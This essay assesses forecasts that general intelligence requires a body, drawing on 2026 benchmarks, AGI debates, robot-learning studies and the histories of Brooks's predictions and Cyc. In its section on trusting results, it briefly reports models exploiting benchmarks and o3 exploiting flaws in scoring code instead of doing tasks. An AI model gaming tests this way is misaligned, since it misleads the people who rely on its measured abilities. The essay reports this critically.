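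The embodiment writers thought that a program that only received symbols would miss what a creature learns from acting. In ARC-AGI-3, a model acts in a software world and learns from the results. Ma and Narayanan had argued that a software environment could be enough for learning about causes. Even the lower score supports their argument, but only for small worlds with consistent rules, because the games are far simpler than a kitchen.

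The gap between the two scores shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues say that treating such a gain as added intelligence is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use and developers rarely disclose how its parts fit together. They also recommend giving the human participants the same tools. The choice between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly matters for the forecast about bodies, because neither harness has physical sensors or actuators.

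METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures success at software and other computer tasks by how long the tasks take skilled people. It fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The horizon was a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and more than two hours for GPT-5 in 2025, and later models have had much longer horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon would still fail at half of two-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on it for work of that length.

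The best-documented results for strictly disembodied systems are older. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, the August 2025 model trained only on text, reports high scores without tools, with about 80 per cent on the hard science questions of GPQA and more than 90 per cent on that year's AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

### How far to trust the results

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves, or on very similar artificial data, and performance then drops when conditions change slightly. One study they cite found that medical models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the test. An agent that can run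 code may also cheat. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring code of some tests instead of doing the task.

These are good reasons to discount any single number. They would justify discounting all the results only if the abilities disappeared outside the tests. Programming and mathematical abilities clearly don't, since many people use models for both every day.

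Open problems are harder to game because nobody knows the answers beforehand. Language models have produced correct proofs for some of the problems left unsolved by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept this, but following the mathematician Terence Tao, they attribute the proofs mainly to fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and they note that some Erdős problems have stayed open because few people tried them. Both points may well be true, but a graduate student who solved an obscure problem by combining known techniques would get credit for reasoning, and the forecasters did not predict that machines without bodies would solve only obscure problems.

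The role of people in these results is a more serious limitation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models depend on people to set up the task, evaluate the attempts and correct mistakes. OpenAI says Astra has "helped" to solve long-standing problems, which leaves open how much of the work people did. A system that needs an expert to choose its problems and check its answers is still some way from doing a researcher's job. But the expert contributes judgement and seldom does physical work for the model.

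The answer to the first question is therefore yes. Machines without physical sensors and actuators have become competent in language, mathematics, programming and expert knowledge. Text-only models have too, though at a somewhat lower level. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call this competence general intelligence.

### Researchers who say that AGI has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in a 2026 *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Johnson describes their case in an article for the university. They first reject requirements that no individual person meets, such as knowing everything or mastering every field. They also argue that a machine doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people.

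They then consider three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, much as one might when judging a person. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that leading models meet the lower two. They reply to the objection that models invent facts by saying that people have false memories and biases and are still intelligent.

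They answer the objection about bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case shows that someone can reason superbly without being able to move, but not that someone could learn to reason that way without ever having had a body, since he walked and handled things until early adulthood and could see and hear all his life. The embodiment forecasts were mostly about learning, so language models, which have never had a body, are much better counterexamples than Hawking.

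*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that the comment slips from general intelligence to AGI. The difference matters because one could agree that models have general intelligence in the loose sense in which an ordinary person has it, and still deny that they meet any published standard for AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked the AI of early 2026 against the most prominent definitions and answered no. He found it superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all people at others.

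The argument resumed after Astra's release. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester faults Huang for never defining the term. It also faults Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for now appealing to ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

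### Would a body supply what is missing?

Denying that current systems are generally intelligent supports the embodiment forecast only if the ability they lack requires a body. Most such denials don't mention bodies.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues identify the main deficiencies as unreliability in new situations, trouble with long chains of reasoning, dependence on human help and a lack of lasting goals. They also describe an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Developers can penalise overconfidence without giving a model a body, for example by training it to minimise its Brier score, even if creatures with bodies learn caution because mistakes hurt them.

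The missing long-term memory is a clearer case. If engineers put GPT-5 in charge of a robot and changed nothing else, it would still forget yesterday's events. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, who are sympathetic to embodiment, attribute this to how the models learn. Training is long and expensive, and afterwards the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Attempts to keep updating them tend to damage what the model has already learned, whereas people consolidate new memories during sleep with little loss of old ones. Robot builders have to solve this problem with learning methods too.

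Defenders of embodiment have a better argument based on lasting goals. Animals have goals largely because they have to keep their bodies alive, and Varela and the enactivists treat this as the basis of cognition. A language model has nothing comparable. But according to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors deny that more autonomy makes a system more intelligent, and Ma and Narayanan think that a software agent could get its motivation from an external source of values. Even if intelligence requires goals, defenders of embodiment would still have to show that engineers can't supply them in software.

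LeCun has long argued that language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He wants machines to learn largely by predicting video, which would give them something like sight but not a body. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. He therefore disagrees with Brooks about whether intelligence needs a physical body, although both think language models are the wrong approach.

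Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the deeper objection that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, including photographs they have never seen, but few people would say that pigeons reason abstractly. The objection is sound, but when critics use it to predict that models will fail in unfamiliar conditions, they are making a claim about capability, which testers can check. If a model performed reliably everywhere and a critic still objected to its inner workings, the dispute would then be about understanding rather than capability.

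### Researchers who still hold that a body is necessary

A few researchers make the strong claim. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews neuroscience findings on how higher abilities, including language, depend on the body as a person develops. He generalises from these to machines and concludes that AGI needs a physical body. The generalisation was doubtful even in 2019, because it assumes a machine would have to develop as a child does. Language was one of his own examples, and within a few years machines were using it fluently without having developed that way.

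*Embodied Intelligence* (2025) also treats the body as the key to general AI and says that purely computational approaches work poorly in complex real-world settings. It lists several failed attempts at AGI, including the General Problem Solver, an early symbolic program, and the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative. But the military programme also funded a self-driving vehicle, so its failure is poor evidence that the problem was the lack of a body.

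In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2025, Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. They observe that every agreed example of intelligence has a body, and that complex behaviour in animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. The observation is true, but those examples also all have living cells and a metabolism, which the same reasoning would make necessary too. They also suggest thinking of intelligence as behaviour that helps an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, which requires something like a body almost by definition.

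Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis is weaker than it first appears, because they count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on an environment. A simulated creature in a simulated world could satisfy them but would not satisfy Brooks. They also write that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. If the two differ in what a system can do, testers could look for the difference, but the paper names no task that would reveal it, so no test result could count against the hypothesis.

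Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, reaches a more cautious conclusion in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). He counts embodiment among 23 "structural constraints" on general intelligence. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but had lost access to certain bodily signals and made bad decisions. He also argues that the newest robots learn in the wrong order, since their controllers get most of their concepts from internet text and pictures before they learn to move. But he thinks the evidence so far doesn't support the strong claim that general intelligence is impossible without a body. He accepts the moderate claim that embodied experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

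This fits awkwardly with his own method. Bakshi says that he keeps a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, not just the human kind. If the evidence doesn't show that a disembodied system must fall short, embodiment hasn't passed that test. He could reply that his rule requires only that a system without the constraint would fail in some substantial class of domains, and that tasks involving physical objects are such a class. In that case his view is close to Ma and Narayanan's position on physical intuition. The moderate claim is the most plausible one in this group, and researchers could test it by looking for tasks on which even very strong language models keep failing until they gain physical experience.

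### Verdicts

The table gives the verdicts as of October 2026. The first three rows are the same forecast under the three kinds of definition.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No disembodied system will be competent across a wide range of mental tasks | Failed |
| No disembodied system will match skilled people across non-physical occupations | Still open |
| No disembodied system will do everything people can do, including physical work | Not scorable |
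| Kremelberg: AGI cannot be achieved without a physical body | Still open |
| Fellous and colleagues: embodiment is necessary for "actual" general intelligence | Not scorable |
| Bakshi: embodied experience provides cognitive structures that language alone cannot | Still open |

The first verdict doesn't depend on accepting that AGI has arrived. It is compatible with GPT-5's 57 points and Todd's answer of no, which concern how complete and even the competence is rather than whether it is wide. Someone who requires AGI to do every intellectual task a human can would leave this row open as well. That standard is defensible, but it's hard to find in the older forecasts, which predicted that disembodied machines would get stuck much earlier.

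The occupational claim is open because nobody has tested systems across the whole range of desk jobs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is weak evidence about ability because firms may be slow to adopt a capable system for legal or organisational reasons. The results on mathematics and programming are impressive, but they come from the work that is easiest to check automatically. If a disembodied system matches skilled people across desk jobs, the occupational claim will fail too, and so will Kremelberg's unless he defines AGI to include physical work.

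## Forecasts about robots and physical skill

The people who doubted disembodied machines may have been most accurate about physical work. Moravec and Brooks both expected perception, movement and object handling to be harder to build than reasoning. Brooks also thought that a robot would do badly if its knowledge didn't come from its own sensing and acting.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Four of the predictions that Brooks published on 1 January 2018 concern physical skill. In the table, NET means "no earlier than".

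| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow paths | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | NET 2028 | Accurate, called 18 months early |
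| A robot can carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Accurate, with deployment called 18 months early |

Brooks writes that his two dates for home products are "in real danger" because no laboratory has shown the required ability. But these are "no earlier than" (NET) dates, so they can't be wrong because the products arrive late. The 2040 date for dexterous hands, which he marked "I hope!", is the only one in the table that he could miss by being too optimistic.

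Brooks made these predictions and is also the main source for the claim that nobody has done these things, and he has been somewhat flexible about what counts. In January 2026 he excluded small four-legged robots from the home prediction, saying they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful. His 2018 wording mentioned neither safety nor usefulness. His other objection, that four-legged robots are wider than people, is fairer, since he had specified narrow paths. He also wrote in January that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks in elderly care, but in the summer he wrote that nobody had demonstrated even one reliably. The prediction required several tasks, so this change doesn't affect the result.

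Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he is scathing about the makers of humanoid robots. But he has unusual experience, because another company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also quotes people with the opposite interest. For example, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, said in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that the company was still trying to work out how to build one that does useful work.

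Other people's robot designs provide more independent evidence. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented household robot systems of 2025, built by the company Physical Intelligence. The robots had two-fingered grippers instead of dexterous hands, and they moved on wheels, so they were not built for stairs. They tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, which is impressive but falls short of getting around a whole house.

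Brooks's 2018 forecasts also bear on his 1990 argument that language becomes simple once a creature can move and sense. He predicted a laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term context no earlier than 2023, dexterous hands no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. By 2018, then, he apparently expected machines to hold good conversations before they had dexterous hands.

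### His predictions for the decade to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks wrote that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He added that walking humanoids will remain unsafe for people to be near unless engineers invent new types of mechanical systems. Although the first prediction says "beyond 2036", the list covers only the years up to 1 January 2036.

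"Pathetic" is hard to score, especially since Brooks says dexterity may improve markedly and still deserve the word. His January 2026 post suggests a better test, based on people's ability to grasp things they can't see and to hold several small objects in one hand while manipulating them. A scorer could choose a set of such tasks now, time people on them, and give the same tasks to commercially available robots at the end of 2035.

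The safety forecast is based on an estimate that the danger from a walking robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight. A robot twice as heavy would then be about eight times as dangerous if it fell on someone. Manufacturers can make lighter robots, but Brooks points out that these aren't strong enough to support an elderly person. He made an exception for new mechanical systems, so the invention of one would not make his forecast wrong.

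His forecast about language models doesn't mention bodies. He expects that models that can explain which data led to their outputs will be key to good products, and that developers will surround the models with mechanisms that restrict what they do. In January he counted Gemini's links to sources as progress, but a link to a page that supports an answer doesn't show which training data produced the answer.

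### How a vision-language-action model works

π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model, is a good example of a vision-language-action model.

The developers begin with a vision-language model that has already learned from text and images on the web. They then collect recordings of robots doing tasks, typically while a person operates them. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and the movements that followed. Software converts all of this into tokens or similar lists of numbers, and compresses short sequences of movement into tokens of their own. Predicting a movement then becomes the same kind of problem as predicting a word. Training reduces

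−log π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the recorded movement, o is what the robot's sensors deliver, ℓ is the instruction, and π is the probability the model gives to that movement.

Generating a movement token by token is too slow for smooth control, so in a second stage the developers add a smaller network that produces continuous movements. They mix a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1, and train the network to estimate the difference a − ω. In use, the network starts from pure noise and corrects it in ten steps. Suppose a joint's target is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the noise is −0.4. The difference is 1.0, so if the network estimates it correctly at each step, ten steps of 0.1 bring the value to 0.6.

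When someone asks the robot to clean a bedroom, the model first writes itself a smaller task, such as "pick up pillow". It then generates movements for that task alone:

π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) × π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ)

Here ℓ′ is the smaller task. The movements consist of 18 or 19 numbers that set targets, 50 times a second, for two arms, their grippers, the torso and the wheels. A simple feedback controller moves the motors towards those targets. The model receives images and the robot's own position and speed, but no touch or force readings.

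Only a small part of the training data came from the kind of robot used in the final tests. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory robots, and captioned pictures from the web.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar objects

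Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Many tasks took two to five minutes. A person gave one general command, and the model chose the intermediate steps. The team reports that the model succeeded consistently, but the score is roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink scores about 50 per cent. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

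More human guidance would not have helped much with choosing the steps. In mock homes, the robot did slightly worse when an expert chose the steps instead of the model. It did worst when GPT-4 chose them, even though the team described the task to GPT-4 and gave it a list of common steps to choose from.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests a later model, VLAct, on real robot arms, again with ten trials per task. On familiar short tasks, VLAct succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for a similar model without VLAct's extra stage of training. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, the success rates were 82.5 and 47.5 per cent. One version replaced every object with something from a category missing from the robot training, such as a toy chicken or a pepper.

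Robots also earned credit for each step of these longer tasks. A robot that completes each of three steps with a probability of 0.825, independently of the others, will finish all three in only about 56 per cent of runs. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. A robot that succeeds in eight out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

Results on other tests are much lower. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that a version of π0.5 averaged 24 per cent on tasks it hadn't trained on. On tasks it had trained on, the model always managed to take meat off a grill but never managed to fit a peg, place cups or put a shape into a shape sorter. Those three tasks all require precise alignment. Since the model failed them even after training on them, unfamiliarity can't be the only problem.

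A model's score depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), researchers gave several models the same additional training on 50 demonstrations. π0.5 then scored 96.9 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, but 41.4 per cent on RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens, and only 21.5 per cent on RoboCasa's picking and placing tasks. π0.5's scores are no longer the best available, since Physical Intelligence has presented a successor that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe as having "emergent capabilities".

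### What pretraining contributes

If physical skill followed from skill with language, a better language model should make a better robot controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA*. They converted nine vision-language models into robot controllers by the same method, adding less than one per cent new parameters, and trained the controllers on three sets of simulated tasks.

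Pretraining helped a lot. Controllers that started from random values collapsed on two of the three benchmarks. Another study, *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), found that performance dropped by more than 20 per cent on every benchmark without pretraining, and *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that random starting values gave much worse results.

But a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot. On the Calvin benchmark, models that answered questions about images better also controlled the robot better, but the other two benchmarks showed no clear relation. Kosmos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded in 60.4 per cent of trials on SimplerEnv, while the largest, with 31 billion, succeeded in 44.8 per cent. *StarVLA-α* reports that stronger pretrained models generally did better. The results may differ because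 it compared successive versions of one model family, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared several families.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on questions about distances, positions and robot actions before converting the models into robot controllers. The training improved the models' answers, but none of the resulting controllers beat the original. So a model can get better at answering questions about physical tasks without getting better at doing them, which is roughly what the embodiment writers expected.

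Next, the team froze parts of the models during robot training. Freezing the part that processes images reduced one model's average on Calvin from 4.06 completed tasks in a row, out of five, to 2.82. Freezing the numbers that represent words reduced it only to 3.87. Zhang and colleagues concluded that vision is the main bottleneck. Their conclusion seems right, but these results don't show that language contributes little. The rest of the language network was still learning, and a part that works well without further training may already contain what the robot needs.

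A further experiment used real photographs of robots at work to check whether the models were simply unused to simulated images. The team first trained a model to predict the robot's movements from these photographs, then froze its vision during the final robot training. The model scored 45.7 per cent if its vision had been free to change in the first stage, but only 28.0 per cent if its vision had been frozen then too, about the same as the 27.6 per cent of a model that skipped the first stage. The web pictures had evidently not taught the model all the visual details it needed for movement.

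Web data seem to help robots most with unfamiliar things. When Black and colleagues left web data out of π0.5's robot training, overall performance on household tasks didn't change significantly, but the robot became worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects and at choosing its next step. This version had still started from a pretrained vision-language model, so the experiment measures only the effect of further web training.

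None of these studies separates the effect of text from that of images, because a model that starts from random values has been trained on neither. *LA4VLA* (2026) comes closest. It removed the images from robot recordings and trained a model on the remaining instructions, joint positions and movements. This improved the model's later performance with vision, but the data still came from robots. A proper test would first train copies of the same network on text, images, both or neither, and then train every copy on the same robot recordings.

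*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost benchmark that tested real robots on simple tasks in more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each. ACT, an older kind of controller that learns from demonstrations alone, without such pretraining, succeeded in 18 per cent of familiar trials and 8 per cent of unfamiliar ones. ACT also differs from newer controllers in other ways, so its low scores don't measure how much pretraining helps.

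### Did the top and the bottom meet?

In 1988 Moravec expected that top-down work on reasoning programs would eventually meet bottom-up work on robots that sense and move. In 1990 Harnad, without naming Moravec, called this expectation "hopelessly modular" and argued that there was "only one viable route from sense to symbols", from the ground up.

Harnad's example was a zebra. Someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight once they learn that it is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through the words "horse" and "stripes". Harnad argued that if a system starts with words that connect only to other words, attaching a camera later doesn't solve the hard part, which is picking out the things that the words refer to.

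Developers have built vision-language-action models largely in the order he rejected, usually training a network on text first, then on pictures with text, and then on movement. When someone names an object, the resulting robots can often find it and pick it up, even if no object of that kind appeared in their robot training. The two lines of work seem to have met in these models.

Harnad has two good replies. The first is that his argument concerned symbol systems in the strict sense, which manipulate tokens by explicit rules. He denied that neural networks were symbol systems, and training them on captioned pictures resembles his own proposal. He could also reply that language and movement did not meet as separate modules. GPT-4 did badly when researchers simply had it choose a robot's next steps, and controllers did badly when their vision components stayed frozen. In the successful systems,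 every part changed as the system learned to move. However, the human expert also did slightly worse than π0.5 at choosing steps, so GPT-4's poor results may have come partly from lacking information about what this particular robot could do.

Moravec's defenders have to interpret his words loosely as well. The reasoning programs he knew were written by hand, and he imagined that robots would grow more competent until they met those programs. Today's robots contribute recordings of movement to a network that learned most of its concepts from other data. If they also inherit problems from the old symbolic programs, as *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* argues, the top-down approach may have absorbed the bottom-up one rather than met it. I think "meeting" is still a reasonable description of a single network that answers questions and moves an arm, but it came about differently from how Moravec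 imagined.

### Are robots just short of data?

Many engineers would give a simpler explanation for the gap between language models and robots, which is that the web contains trillions of words but hardly any recordings of robot movement. If they are right, Moravec's paradox could be a temporary result of what people happened to record.

Black and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. They trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different samples the same. Performance generally improved as the number of locations rose, so variety mattered and not just the number of hours. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well in new homes as a version that had trained in those homes.

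Much larger collections of movement data now exist. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real movement. Its developers report that it scored 57.4 per cent on RoboCasa365, a broad set of simulated household tasks, 10.8 points above the previous best. A nine-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has about 46,000 hours of experience, and Brooks thinks such a child can do almost any of a delivery driver's tasks if the packages are lighter. But the child also has touch, an evolved brain and a single body to learn, while the robot had to perform in a simulator, so comparing hours alone shows little.

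The comparison with language models is also unfair to robots. In 100,000 hours, a person speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 900 million words. The strongest text-only models have learned from trillions of tokens, and a model trained on only 900 million words would be far weaker. An hour of robot video contains much more raw information than an hour of speech, but most of it is repetitive, and nobody knows how much text would be equivalent to an hour of video for training.

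Brooks argues instead, in his January post, that developers collect the wrong data and train robots to learn the wrong thing. He says they ignore forces and inertia and treat robots as "just apps with legs and arms". π0.5 fits this description fairly well, because it learns from images and positions, and it commands targets instead of forces. More recordings of the same kind might never teach a robot how hard to support a person who is about to fall.

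Several experiments could separate these explanations. The most obvious is to keep adding varied data and fit a curve to the failure rate:

f(D) = c + kD^(−α)

Here D is the amount of data, k and α describe how quickly more data reduces failures, and c is the failure rate that would remain however much of the same data was added. If a shortage of data fully explains the failures, c should be close to zero. If c is zero and every tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate, a system that fails 42.6 per cent of the time after 100,000 hours of data would need 10 million hours to get down to about 11 per cent. If the failure rate levels off well before that, developers need something besides more hours of data.

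Researchers could also let a skilled person operate the same robot remotely, using only its cameras and grippers. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the hardware is good enough and the model has more to learn. If the person also fails, more recordings won't help much. Adding touch and force sensors while keeping the hours of recordings fixed would test Brooks's explanation directly.

The scarcity of training data for a skill and the difficulty of that skill may be partly the same thing. If a robot needs a thousand times as many examples to load a dishwasher as a model needs to learn algebra, it is natural to call loading a dishwasher harder. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement, which one could describe as an enormous amount of data. His observation about which abilities are easy for machines doesn't depend on why they are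 easy.

### Verdicts

As of October 2026, the forecasts about physical skill stand as follows.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Moravec: perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning | Held |
| Moravec: work on reasoning and work on robots will meet | Partly held |
| Harnad: a system of explicit symbols cannot be connected to the senses from the top down (literal reading) | Held |
| Harnad: no system that learns language first can have its words connected to objects (wider reading) | Failed |
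| Brooks (1990): a robot will do badly unless its knowledge is built up from its own sensing and acting (charitable reading) | Partly held |
| Brooks (2018): no lab demonstration of delivery to inside the front door before 2025 | Held |
| Brooks (2018): no lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any home before 2026 | Held |
| Brooks (2018): no such home robot on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035 | Still open |
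| Brooks (2018): no deployed robot for delivery to inside the door, or for several kinds of physical care, before 2028 | Still open |
| Brooks (2018): dexterous hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Still open |
| Brooks (2025): robots' dexterity will remain pathetic, and walking humanoids unsafe without new mechanical systems, until 2036 | Still open |
| Brooks (2025): language models that can explain which data led to their outputs will be key to good products | Still open |

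The verdict on Moravec's paradox applies to handling varied objects in ordinary surroundings. Humanoid robots can dance and do somersaults, though Brooks says they practise these routines for particular floors and walls. Movement under controlled conditions has proved easier than putting away dishes in an unfamiliar home.

Harnad's literal claim has held so far. Decades of attempts to connect hand-written symbolic programs to the senses, beginning with robots such as Shakey, have not come close to ordinary human abilities, though someone could still succeed. The wider claim fails as a forecast about what machines can do, but this failure does not refute it as a claim about what they understand.

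Brooks's 1990 claim, earlier scored "still open", was partly right. He was right that a controller needs experience of sensing and moving, and that knowledge from text and pictures is not enough. But the experience doesn't have to be the robot's own. A version of π0.5 trained only on recordings from the test homes did much worse than one that had also learned from other robots and the web.

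## How the opposing forecasts did

The embodiment writers got a good deal wrong, but so do most people who make predictions about AI. To judge their record fairly, we need to compare it with that of people who thought at the time that a machine could do without a body. The same scoring procedure works for both sides. It helps to split each opposing forecast into an outcome (what a machine without a body would be able to do) and a mechanism (how engineers would give it that ability), because someone can be right about the outcome and still have backed a method that failed.

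### Intelligence from hand-written symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University gave the symbol system hypothesis its best-known form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976. They claimed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. Their claim meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out, on analysis, to be a machine of this kind, and that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent.

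They didn't say that a body was unnecessary. Their sufficiency claim implies this only if a machine can have symbols without having sensors, which their definitions allow. An expression stands for an object if the machine can use it to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object, and the object could be a cup or another list in the computer's memory. But they defined general intelligence as appropriate behaviour "in any real situation", which presumably includes working in a kitchen, so a machine that could only type would not fully meet their standard.

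The verdict also depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes a loose reading on which every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory is a symbol. On that reading, the hypothesis means little more than that intelligence can run on a digital computer, and language models are good evidence for that. But Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis went far beyond the general powers of computers, because it specified how an intelligent machine must be organised. Language models don't support this stricter reading, because their abilities depend on billions of learned values, and engineers usually can't point to an expression in the network that stands for an object such as a cup.

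Newell and Simon proposed heuristic search as the mechanism of intelligence. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A chess program can easily recognise checkmate and list the legal moves, but it has no way to generate only winning moves, so it must try alternatives and estimate which are promising. Since time is limited, intelligence consists largely in choosing well what to try next.

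Newell and Simon's idea of combining a generator with a test has held up better than one might expect. When developers train language models on problems with checkable answers, the model generates many attempts and a program tests them. But the model gets most of its skill from text, while Newell and Simon's programs relied on rules that people wrote, in one case after studying what volunteers said while they solved problems aloud.

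### Cyc and the case for entering common knowledge by hand

Douglas Lenat, who founded Cyc, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought that knowledge mattered far more than search. Their 1987 paper, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, illustrated this with Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Adding several kinds of chemical knowledge reduced the number to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more type of measurement reduced it to one.

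Programs like Dendral contained knowledge of only one field, so Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a machine with the general knowledge that everyone shares. In their plan, people would first enter a large store of knowledge by hand, the machine would then learn faster by reading, and it would finally make discoveries of its own. They estimated that the store would hold under a million frames, which are bundles of facts about a concept. They reached one estimate, 900,000, by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each.

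They acknowledged that perception and movement were an obvious difficulty for their approach, and proposed to describe both in enough detail for the program to understand people perceiving and moving, and to do simple reasoning about it. They even accepted that everyday metaphors rest on bodily notions such as up, pain and cold. Glenberg and Robertson would have agreed about the metaphors, but they thought a machine needed more than descriptions.

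Lenat and Feigenbaum also anticipated LeCun's point that writers leave out what everyone knows. Cyc's staff therefore went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and recorded what each writer had taken for granted. For instance, if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a machine couldn't pick up such knowledge by itself at first, because a learner who knows little learns slowly. They dismissed several hoped-for shortcuts, including "If only our neural net were big enough", because they thought the world isn't like that. But the first machines with broad common knowledge were very big neural networks that started from random values.

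Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay from 2025, describes what became of the project. The table compares the plan with Liu's figures.

| | Plan in 1987 | Cyc after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten years of hand entry, then about ten of learning by reading | 40 years, without the expected breakthrough |
| Labour | About 200 person-years for hand entry | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | About $50 million for hand entry | $200 million |
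| Contents | Under a million frames | About 30 million rules |

The contents aren't comparable, since one frame can hold many facts, and the dollar figures aren't adjusted for inflation. But Cyc had about ten times the planned labour, so it is hard to argue that the method never got a proper trial. According to Liu's summary, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, but adds that Cycorp, the company behind it, was secretive, which makes any outside assessment less certain.

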